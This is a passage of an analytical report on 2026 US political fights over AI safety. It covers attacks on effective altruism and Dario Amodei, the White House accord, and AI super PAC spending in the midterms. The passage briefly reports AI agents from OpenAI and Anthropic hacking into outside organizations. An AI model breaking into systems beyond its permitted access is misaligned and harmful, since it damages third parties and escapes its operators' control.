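The following week a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. Later accounts were less precise. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it "a White House memo", which makes it sound official. Its circulation suggests that someone at the White House found it useful,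 but doesn't show that the president or his staff asked for it.

The memo's title, which Singer gives, presents it as an opposition research file, the kind campaigns compile on rival candidates. Its author wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The author also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried and discussed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but didn't tie those three topics directly to Amodei.

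The line about foreigners is the closest to the truth, since global health gets the largest share of the movement's money. The line about shrimp is much further from it, because animal welfare of all kinds gets only a small share. A description of the movement that focused on malaria would therefore have been more accurate, but less useful for attacking Amodei.

The memo's section "The Anthropic knot" names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network. The family ties are real, and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. But Curi and Caputo write that Trump's allies were presenting Dario as a founding father of effective altruism, a role that belongs to William MacAskill, Toby Ord and the other Oxford organizers. Singer complained that the memo exaggerated his importance too.

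### Why this movement?

Reporters gave several motives for the attacks, and most of them explain why officials opposed a slowdown better than why they picked effective altruism.

One reason was concern about the economy. Forlini reports that the administration feared a slowdown would sink the stock market, which AI companies had been driving up. Yáñez-Richards, writing for the Spanish news agency EFE, likewise found that Trump and his allies saw warnings about AI as an obstacle to growth. Another reason was competition with China. Officials argued that the country would lose its lead if American labs held back, and Trump said that a conspiracy against data centers was helping only China. Amodei had claimed in his essay that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, but his third step depended on cooperation with governments that the administration regarded as rivals.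 In the week the memo circulated, he and Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone, which probably hurt Amodei's standing with people who already thought he was a "globalist".

The midterm elections were on November 3, and many voters were angry about data centers near their homes. Republicans might find it easier to dismiss worry about AI if Trump could make it look like the belief of a strange sect. Forlini thought opponents of regulation wanted to discredit the public's anxiety before it led to legislation.

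Altman, Hassabis and Musk had supported the same proposal, so Amodei's feud with the administration better explains why he became the face of the problem. After the contract dispute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described them as effectively a licensing regime, an awkward precedent for an administration that now said AI needed no guardrails. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates found Amodei an easy foil because of his politics, and that people around the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

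Republicans also had few votes to lose by insulting effective altruists. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70 percent of members placed themselves on the left, about three quarters were white, and the average age was 32. Leicht had made this argument about Sacks a year earlier, and in 2026 the movement couldn't count on Democrats either. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy". *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation, agreed that the movement deserved criticism but argued that doomerism was far from its worst excess. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, accused the Silicon Valley elite of adopting the philosophy to justify hoarding wealth. Trump's allies disliked the movement because it got in the industry's way,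 while these writers thought it was too close to the industry's billionaires.

### How the press carried the charge

Conservative outlets were looking into the movement's money before September. In May the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced Humans First, a group courting Trump supporters, to a project of the Center for AI Safety, and added that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether "its" refers to the group or the center. If it refers to the center, the connection is old, because Open Philanthropy made its exit grant to the center in October 2023.

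The language became harsher after Amodei's essay. The *New York Post* warned readers that Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown had ties to effective altruism, which it called a "wacky cult". The Daily Caller used the phrase "The AI Doomsday Cartel", which is a stronger charge than having odd beliefs because it implies that competitors secretly agreed to act together.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed attempt to support that charge in October. Its reporters said they had investigated evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. They laid out a sequence of events:

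- On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.
- On July 23, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill in the House.
- On July 28, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*.
- On August 26, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, published a 91-page investigation of the hack.
- In September, Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay.

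For most of the steps, the reporters then listed connections between the participants and effective altruism. They reported that some participants had worked for groups that Coefficient Giving funds, several had accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a few had married, dated or lived with one another. Many of these links are accurate. For example, Paul Christiano did live in the same house as Amodei, as Open Philanthropy itself disclosed in 2017. Others are wrong or prove less than they seem to.

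| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Lab employees called on the government to slow AI development | They asked for help developing the tools that a slowdown would need |
| Page Hedley, whose group helped organize the statement, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund | Hedley was there from 2024 to 2025; FTX had collapsed in November 2022 |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | He was one of several founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its public face |
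| Effective altruists exploited a "standalone" incident | The agents also hacked Modal Labs, and Anthropic disclosed days later that its own models had broken into three organizations |
| Obernolte's bill was part of the response to the hack | He introduced an amended version, so he had been working on the bill before |

The first error matters most because it turns a request for options into a demand for a slowdown. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote in their comments that they wanted to slow down, but the joint statement contained no such request.

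Even an accurate link is evidence of coordination only if it would be less likely without coordination. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety policy work, so almost any two groups in the field will have a grant, a former colleague or a friend in common. The reporters would have found the same links if every group had acted alone. Forum accounts are even weaker evidence, since anyone can open one.

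The sequence also has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI's agents did something alarming, and people who had worried about such things for years responded in the ways their jobs allowed. Legislators introduced bills, researchers investigated and employees signed a statement. Lieu's part fits this well. In 2024 he said he needed to know the specific threat or harm before legislating, and in July 2026 he cited the Hugging Face hack as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. The reporters point out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to his campaign committee, which is a fair reason to look more closely at him, but they don't show that the money affected the bill.

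Their best evidence concerns Coxon's resignation. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted the thread within 15 minutes. They included Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which advanced AI ends in disaster. Somebody probably told them to watch for the thread, though they could have read the interview and gone looking for Coxon.

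That would show that Coxon had planned his publicity and perhaps had help from campaigners, as people who resign in protest often do. It wouldn't connect him to Amodei. Coxon had just accused Amodei's company of gambling with people's lives as its share sale approached. The theory also needs Altman and Musk to have taken part, since the reporters treat the executives' quick support as part of the pattern. The two men were opponents in court, and neither had much reason to go along with a plan by effective altruists.

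Some of the coordination was never secret. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, openly gave *Pacing the Frontier* organizational support. To prove a hidden plan covering the whole summer, a reporter would need something such as:

- messages between the groups, from before the events, that divided up the work;
- a draft of Amodei's essay in the hands of campaigners, or advance notice to him of Coxon's resignation;
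- payments to Coxon, or to a publicity firm working for him;
- an account from someone who took part.

The Stanford Review presented none of these. Its reporters conceded that the proposals might well reduce existential risk, then questioned the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what those motives were.

The evidence of hidden payments is somewhat better on the other side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had likely taken money to share articles favorable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most didn't mention a sponsor, but one post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, a group with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That is direct evidence for that post. The case against the other influencers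 is still an inference, and Model Republic is published by the Midas Project, an advocacy group critical of AI companies. None of this shows that anyone paid for the Pentagon's posts or for the articles about a cult and a cartel.

### Replies from the movement and Anthropic

Singer wrote that he at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. He said he was no AI doomer and had often criticized some effective altruists for focusing too much on extinction. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the movement, in which 61 percent preferred to spend its resources on the present suffering of humans and animals, while 35 percent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He acknowledged that concern about AI had grown a great deal since, so the survey is a poor guide to the movement in 2026. His larger worry was that Trump would make AI safety a partisan issue, as he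 had with climate change, and so ruin the chance of international cooperation.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more relaxed. He told AFP in November that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that the attention was a chance to explain them. He also said it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. Global health did receive much more in the past, but Coefficient Giving's AI funding grew so fast in 2026 that this may no longer be true.

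Anthropic's leaders mostly replied by distancing themselves from effective altruism, as they had for years. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Dario has said in interviews that he isn't a member. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials are hard to test, because the movement has no membership list. They also leave out the deep ties to the movement that *Time* found among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and the fact that Robinson himself was one of the company's first trustees. It is fair to say that effective altruists helped create Anthropic, but the memo's family tree doesn't show whether they direct it.

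### What the polls can show

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI around the time of the campaign. The Politico figure comes from Forlini, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure comes from The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). Results from David Shor, a Democratic pollster, appear in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

| Poll | Time | Result |
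|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Published in March 2026 | 66% agreed that AI development should slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | 55% said slowing AI development would be good; 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm |
| Politico | Reported September 23 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| David Shor | Autumn, after Coxon's resignation | 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival |

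Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and wondered whether the administration was giving effective altruism the biggest platform it had ever had. That may be right, but the polls don't isolate the campaign's effect. Coxon's thread had been viewed 175 million times by the time the Stanford Review wrote about it, and his resignation, Amodei's essay and the first attacks all happened within about a week, so any of them could have changed opinion. The two Ipsos polls also don't show that the campaign cut support for a slowdown by 11 points, since the questions may have been worded differently.

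To separate the effects, researchers could show the Pentagon's slogan to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone about AI risk, much as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about extinction. They might find that the attacks damaged effective altruism's reputation without making anyone less afraid of AI.

Shor also found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The attacks didn't frighten lawmakers away. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on the danger of superhuman AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told a reporter that about six members of Congress had dropped in on a meeting he had planned with one.

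### The White House Accord

On September 29, two weeks after he called the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with the heads of the companies. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It also reports that Trump had promised that morning never to "stifle the growth" of AI and had rejected calls for guardrails.

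The companies agreed to set up internal controls and risk reviews, hire independent auditors to assess whether the controls worked, and have a board committee at each company examine the findings. They also said they would try to prevent their AI from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", the kind of accident that had alarmed Amodei. Trump, who signed the accord, called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, although its text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. Musk compared the system to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than grading only their own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

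| Amodei's essay | The accord |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees | Outside auditors who assess each company's controls |
| Governments require other labs to accept evaluators | Voluntary, with possible laws later |
| Companies in democracies limit the pace of progress | No reported limit |
| Democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments | No reported provision |

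Amodei therefore got a weaker version of his first step and nothing on speed, which was the point of his essay. After the meeting, he said that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord suggests that the administration's real objection was to a slowdown and binding rules, since it accepted outside audits when they were voluntary. It also shows that the attacks on Amodei committed Trump to little, as he invited Amodei, the memo's main target, to lunch only days after the memo began to circulate.

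It is hard to credit safety advocates with much of this. Trump had other reasons to offer the public something, including the hacking incidents, anger about data centers and an election five weeks away. The companies had their own reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement to a law, and some had good access to him. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Standard. Trump said he might appoint about ten people to watch over the companies, but he didn't name any that day.

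## What did the 2026 election spending show about each side's power?

When Trump signed the accord, people in the AI industry had already spent most of a year trying to influence who would sit in the next Congress. AI super PACs, most of them in two rival networks, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network wanted light federal rules and the other wanted stricter safeguards. Both backed winners in November, but most of those candidates would probably have won anyway. A large part of the industry's aim was to frighten legislators away from regulating AI, and there is little sign that its money did so.

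### The two networks

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. It wants one set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among the other largest donors. Its affiliate Think Big spends on Democrats, and American Mission spends on Republicans. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network had raised more than $140 million by April.

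Public First began a few months later. Its founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Their nonprofit, Public First Action, has three allied super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which is bipartisan. The network wants more transparency from AI companies and has fought attempts to override state laws.

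The two sides are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that both supported some guardrails, and Carson said he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. In the Illinois primaries in March, both networks opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). So a Public First victory did not always mean that the candidate with the strictest views on AI had won.

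### What did Anthropic pay for?

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It may support candidates, but this can't be its main activity. People usually interpret that limit as less than half of its spending.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would go toward backing candidates, and much of the press believed this too. Anthropic's announcement (2026) discussed public education and policy but didn't mention any limit on election spending. In April Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed the limit, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked about the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

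Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July, bringing its total to $40 million. This time Anthropic (2026) said plainly that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Scripps News later reported that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, but this seems to combine an old total with a new gift. The nonprofit had announced the $80 million in June, before the second gift, which would bring the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40 percent.

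The restricted money could still help Public First's candidates indirectly. It could pay for advertisements that praise a politician without telling people how to vote, such as one urging New Jersey residents to call Representative Josh Gottheimer about AI safeguards. Spending it on public education would also let the nonprofit spend more on elections under the usual limit on political activity. If all $40 million went to public education, the group could spend nearly as much from other donors on elections.

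Transformer argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First, because politicians and donors believed Anthropic's wealth was behind its campaigns. If so, the group gained perceived influence at almost no cost. Transformer also suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger", but its later spending showed otherwise. By November Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million.

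### The donors without names

Public First's critics had a stronger complaint about its undisclosed donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in the spring that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic was the only donor it had disclosed, and Anthropic's money could not go to the super PACs, so other donors must have supplied the $5.5 million. They avoided the disclosure required for direct gifts to a super PAC by giving through the nonprofit.

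This is awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but it still leaves voters not knowing who is paying. The criticism came from a friendly publication, since Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving.

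Leading the Future disclosed the donors to its super PACs, but it also funded Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. It was less open about who received its money. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a watchdog's allegation that Think Big and American Mission sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, puts the amount at more than $30 million.

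Employees of AI companies also gave to candidates directly, and the public can look up those gifts once a donor has given $200. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. OpenAI employees made 162, worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them seemed to work on safety. Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Alex Bores of New York and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco.

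An individual may give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. But the candidate controls that money and can hire staff with it, whereas a super PAC must guess what the campaign needs. A dollar given directly is therefore probably worth more than a dollar of super PAC advertising. Anthropic employees' gifts to Bores, however, were only about one percent of what Public First spent on him.

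### A strategy from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that shares one of its strategists and some of its largest donors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. They spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who then lost a Senate primary, and $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Their ads rarely needed to mention crypto, because they could use whatever issue would hurt the target most.

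No super PAC can afford to spend $10 million against every legislator who opposes it, so the strategy depends on the others seeing what happened to Porter and being too afraid to speak up. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, which made the approach look effective. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in February 2026 that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

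Safety advocates accepted the same logic. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that his defeat would teach other politicians that opposing AI companies ends careers. Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's election spending, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She said one junior representative would have little effect on AI law, but the winning side could use the result to send a message to other candidates.

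But Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was growing quickly. So a candidate attacked by the AI industry could expect some sympathy, whereas few voters would have rallied to a candidate because crypto investors disliked him.

### The Bores primary

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the industry's first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, and was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. According to Weigel, he was nowhere near the front of the field when Leading the Future singled him out in November 2025.

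In its first advertisement, Think Big accused Bores of wanting "Albany bureaucrats" to regulate AI and of being "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", as quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called the Bankman-Fried claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had funded effective altruist groups before his arrest, a much weaker connection than the advertisement claimed.

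However, Bores had received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried's political network in the 2022 election cycle, which CoinDesk confirmed from state election filings in March 2026 (*Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*). He was one of only two state-level candidates in New York the network supported. The advertisement's present tense was still misleading, because Bankman-Fried had been convicted two years before it appeared. A later mailer said that Bankman-Fried's "buddies" were bankrolling Bores for Congress, which treated effective altruists in general as friends of a criminal.

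Other advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts with immigration authorities. Bores said he had quit because of the immigration work. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale donated to Leading the Future, so the network evidently chose the attack for its effect on Democratic voters.

Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of spending to support him range from $13 million to $19 million, mostly because they count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported about $13 million from Public First's network, and later reports put it at $15 million. City & State (2026) cited around $18 million, including spending by a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all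 the groups that favored AI safety.

Bores lost on June 23, with 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39 percent. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him, but that spending probably did not cause his loss. Lasher was the favorite, the retiring congressman had endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into a super PAC supporting him. Bores also had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and the attacks had helped make him known.

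The industry didn't gain much from the result either. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them, and he promised much the same AI regulation as Bores. He also supported a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not. The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that Lasher could do more harm to the industry's priorities than Bores, according to an article on Encode's website. Public First failed too, spending $15 million without getting its preferred candidate elected.

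### Why the win rates say so little

After the November election, both networks claimed success. A Bloomberg article in NDTV Profit reported wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17. Those win rates, 85 percent and 59 percent, make the industry look much stronger.

A hypothetical example shows why it may not be. Suppose candidates in safe seats always win and candidates in competitive races win 30 percent of the time, whether or not an AI group supports them.

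| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in safe seats (assumed) | 38 | 7 |
| Winners in safe seats | 38 | 7 |
| Candidates in competitive races (assumed) | 10 | 10 |
| Winners in competitive races | 3 | 3 |
| Total winners | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |

These assumptions reproduce both real results exactly, although under them neither network changed the outcome of any race. The results differ only because the networks backed different numbers of safe candidates. If Public First's competitive candidates would instead have won only one race without its money, it would have added two members to Congress and Leading the Future none, but the table would be the same.

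The real shares are unknown, but Leading the Future did prefer safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed federal filings and found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the rest went to primaries. A safe seat can still have a close primary, and money may matter most there, because voters can't choose by party and often don't know the candidates. Leading the Future's first three winners, in March, were Republicans in primaries for safe Republican seats in Texas and North Carolina. If its money decided any of those primaries, the group had influence that would not show up in the general election results.

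Fairshake also had an 85 percent win rate in 2024, when it backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Politicians feared Fairshake because it had helped to beat a powerful senator, while Leading the Future, with the same win rate, lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most.

### The Democratic wave

That race was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Republicans supported by American Mission also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

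Party explains the results in South Carolina and Florida's 25th district better than AI money does. Graham, the industry's candidate in South Carolina, lost to a Democrat. Carson said his defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but Democrats won all over the country, and most of Public First's Republicans lost too. In the Florida race, Public First's Republican arm spent about $1.6 million helping Scott Singer in his primary, and he then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported.

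Opposition to AI may have made the wave bigger. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll result, 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. That seems high, because AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in David Shor's polling in June and 22nd in the autumn. People asked about a single issue can call it important without ranking it above any other. The question also combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills.

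*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists Democrats who campaigned against data centers and won, including Sherrod Brown, whom crypto money had helped to defeat two years earlier. But Democrats won in Texas and South Carolina that year, so a reporter could make a similar list for almost any Democratic theme. To find the effect of AI as an issue, someone would have to compare these candidates with Democrats in similar districts who said little about it.

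The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters decided them separately from the candidates. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures. This was a clear defeat for the industry, but the votes were mainly about the buildings, and the AI safety community can't take much credit. In Barry's terms, the community was lucky that so many people had come to distrust AI companies for their own reasons.

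### Did the money frighten legislators?

Many other politicians were no quieter about AI after June, which suggests that the attack on Bores did not work as a warning to them. A month after he lost, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill in the House. Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more bills and more discussion, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Some candidates backed by Leading the Future went against its wishes. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won. Jimmy Panetta of California was closer to its position and spoke of preserving American innovation, but the group may have supported him because he already held that view.

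The attack also brought in money for the other side. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group raised $20 million in ten days around the Bores vote. Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A legislator could reasonably conclude from this that becoming a target would attract supporters with $15 million as well as opponents with $8 million.

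Still, fear is hard to observe, because a bill that a nervous legislator never wrote leaves no record. Calidas's remark in February suggests that some members were worried before the primary, though as an advocate for AI rules he had reasons to describe the industry as menacing. The new hacking incidents and the anger about data centers pushed politicians to speak up in the same months, so the money could have silenced a few of them even as politicians overall talked more about AI. Researchers could test this by comparing the bills and speeches of members who faced a serious primary with those of members who didn't, before and after Leading the Future chose its first target. Interviews with staff might also uncover bills that members dropped.

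Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters much more than the industry's money on AI. But the industry may not need to frighten most members. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so a few friendly senators could help block or weaken a bill that most voters want. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028.

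## How do lawmakers and staff judge who is influential, and what follows?

Lawmakers and their aides, like researchers, can't see influence directly, so they judge it by who asks them for meetings, which groups work together and what reporters write. Research in other policy areas suggests that such judgments are informative but biased in predictable ways. A reputation for influence has brought the AI safety community money and allies, but also investigations, subpoenas and a long internal argument about how much power to seek.

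### Why partners look powerful

Surveys that measure influence by reputation assume that people who work in a field are the best judges of one another's influence. *Unpacking reputational power* (Fischer and Sciarini, 2015) tested that assumption with power ratings from ten political decisions in Switzerland, separating factors that should affect such ratings from those that should not. The results were mostly reassuring, but people systematically gave higher ratings to the organizations they worked with. Some may have been promoting themselves, since powerful partners make a person look important, while others may have misjudged their partners.

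A bias like this can change a survey's results considerably. Suppose 30 percent of staffers who have never worked with a group would name it as influential, compared with 60 percent of those who have (both figures are invented). In a sample of 50 staffers, about 33 percent would name a group that had worked with five of them, and 45 percent would name a group that had worked with 25, even if the two groups had the same power.

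A group's reputation also differs from one part of a network to another. Interviews with 168 representatives of American health policy groups showed that they judged an organization's influence partly by their own ties to it, including whether they confided in it, worked in coalitions with it or cared about the same issues. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the Massachusetts senator known for wanting to rein in big companies. In Washington, the official added, "on the left they think EAs are the devil" (quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*).

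Working with many partners may bring real influence as well as a reputation for it. Washington Monthly's *How Interest Groups Really Gain Influence* (2013) describes a study by the political scientists Michael Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz of 115 groups involved in the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003, which added prescription drugs to the government's health insurance for older people. They argue that a group gains influence from its whole portfolio of coalitions on different issues, more than from any single one. On this view, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) probably gained more than the vote itself when they helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, because they became useful to child-safety groups and conservatives who had no particular interest in extinction risk.

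But the Swiss finding can't explain why the community's critics thought it was so powerful. If people overrate their partners, the strongest claims about effective altruists' influence should have come from their allies, but most came from opponents, who had other reasons to make them.

### What congressional aides hear

Congressional aides have to judge quickly who is influential because they can't investigate every group that asks for a meeting. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, based on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, describes them as overworked and underpaid, and short of policy experience because so many leave.

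There is good evidence that aides misjudge voters, which gives some idea of how they might misjudge lobbyists too. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*) surveyed House and Senate chiefs of staff and legislative directors. They got 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Each aide estimated what share of the member's constituents supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared these guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys.

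The aides guessed poorly. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides also tended to think voters agreed with them. On gun sales, the average error differed by 36 percentage points between aides who favored background checks and those who opposed them. Neither long experience in Congress nor a close election made aides noticeably more accurate.

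Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, and less on unions and liberal membership groups, made larger errors. This is only a correlation. Most of the business groups in the survey also took conservative positions, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of hearing from businesses from the effect of hearing from conservatives. They added two experiments to address these limits.

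One experiment tested whether campaign donors change aides' minds, which few aides would admit. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a representative from a business or a union, and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without having to say which ones. The other half saw the same list plus a fifth item, "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average count was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one. The gap implies that about 45 percent of aides had changed their thinking after talking to a donor group.

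That estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 27 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 98 percent. The question also didn't cover whether the money mattered. An aide might have learned something from a group that happened to be a donor.

In the other experiment, aides imagined receiving letters from constituents about a bill. The letters were randomly described as coming from employees of a large local company, ordinary constituents or members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Sixty-two percent of the aides who read about the employees thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of opinion in the district, compared with 34 percent for ordinary constituents and 29 percent for the nonprofit's members. Each group had only 17 to 36 aides, but the gaps between the employees and the other two were large enough that chance is an unlikely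 explanation. The journal later published an erratum to the article, so its figures are best treated as rough.

None of the five policies concerned AI. But the letters experiment suggests that an aide may give the same opinion more or less weight depending on who seems to be behind it. If that holds for AI, a safety nonprofit is at a disadvantage against a large local employer even before an opponent mentions its donors.

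### From seeking meetings to filling rooms

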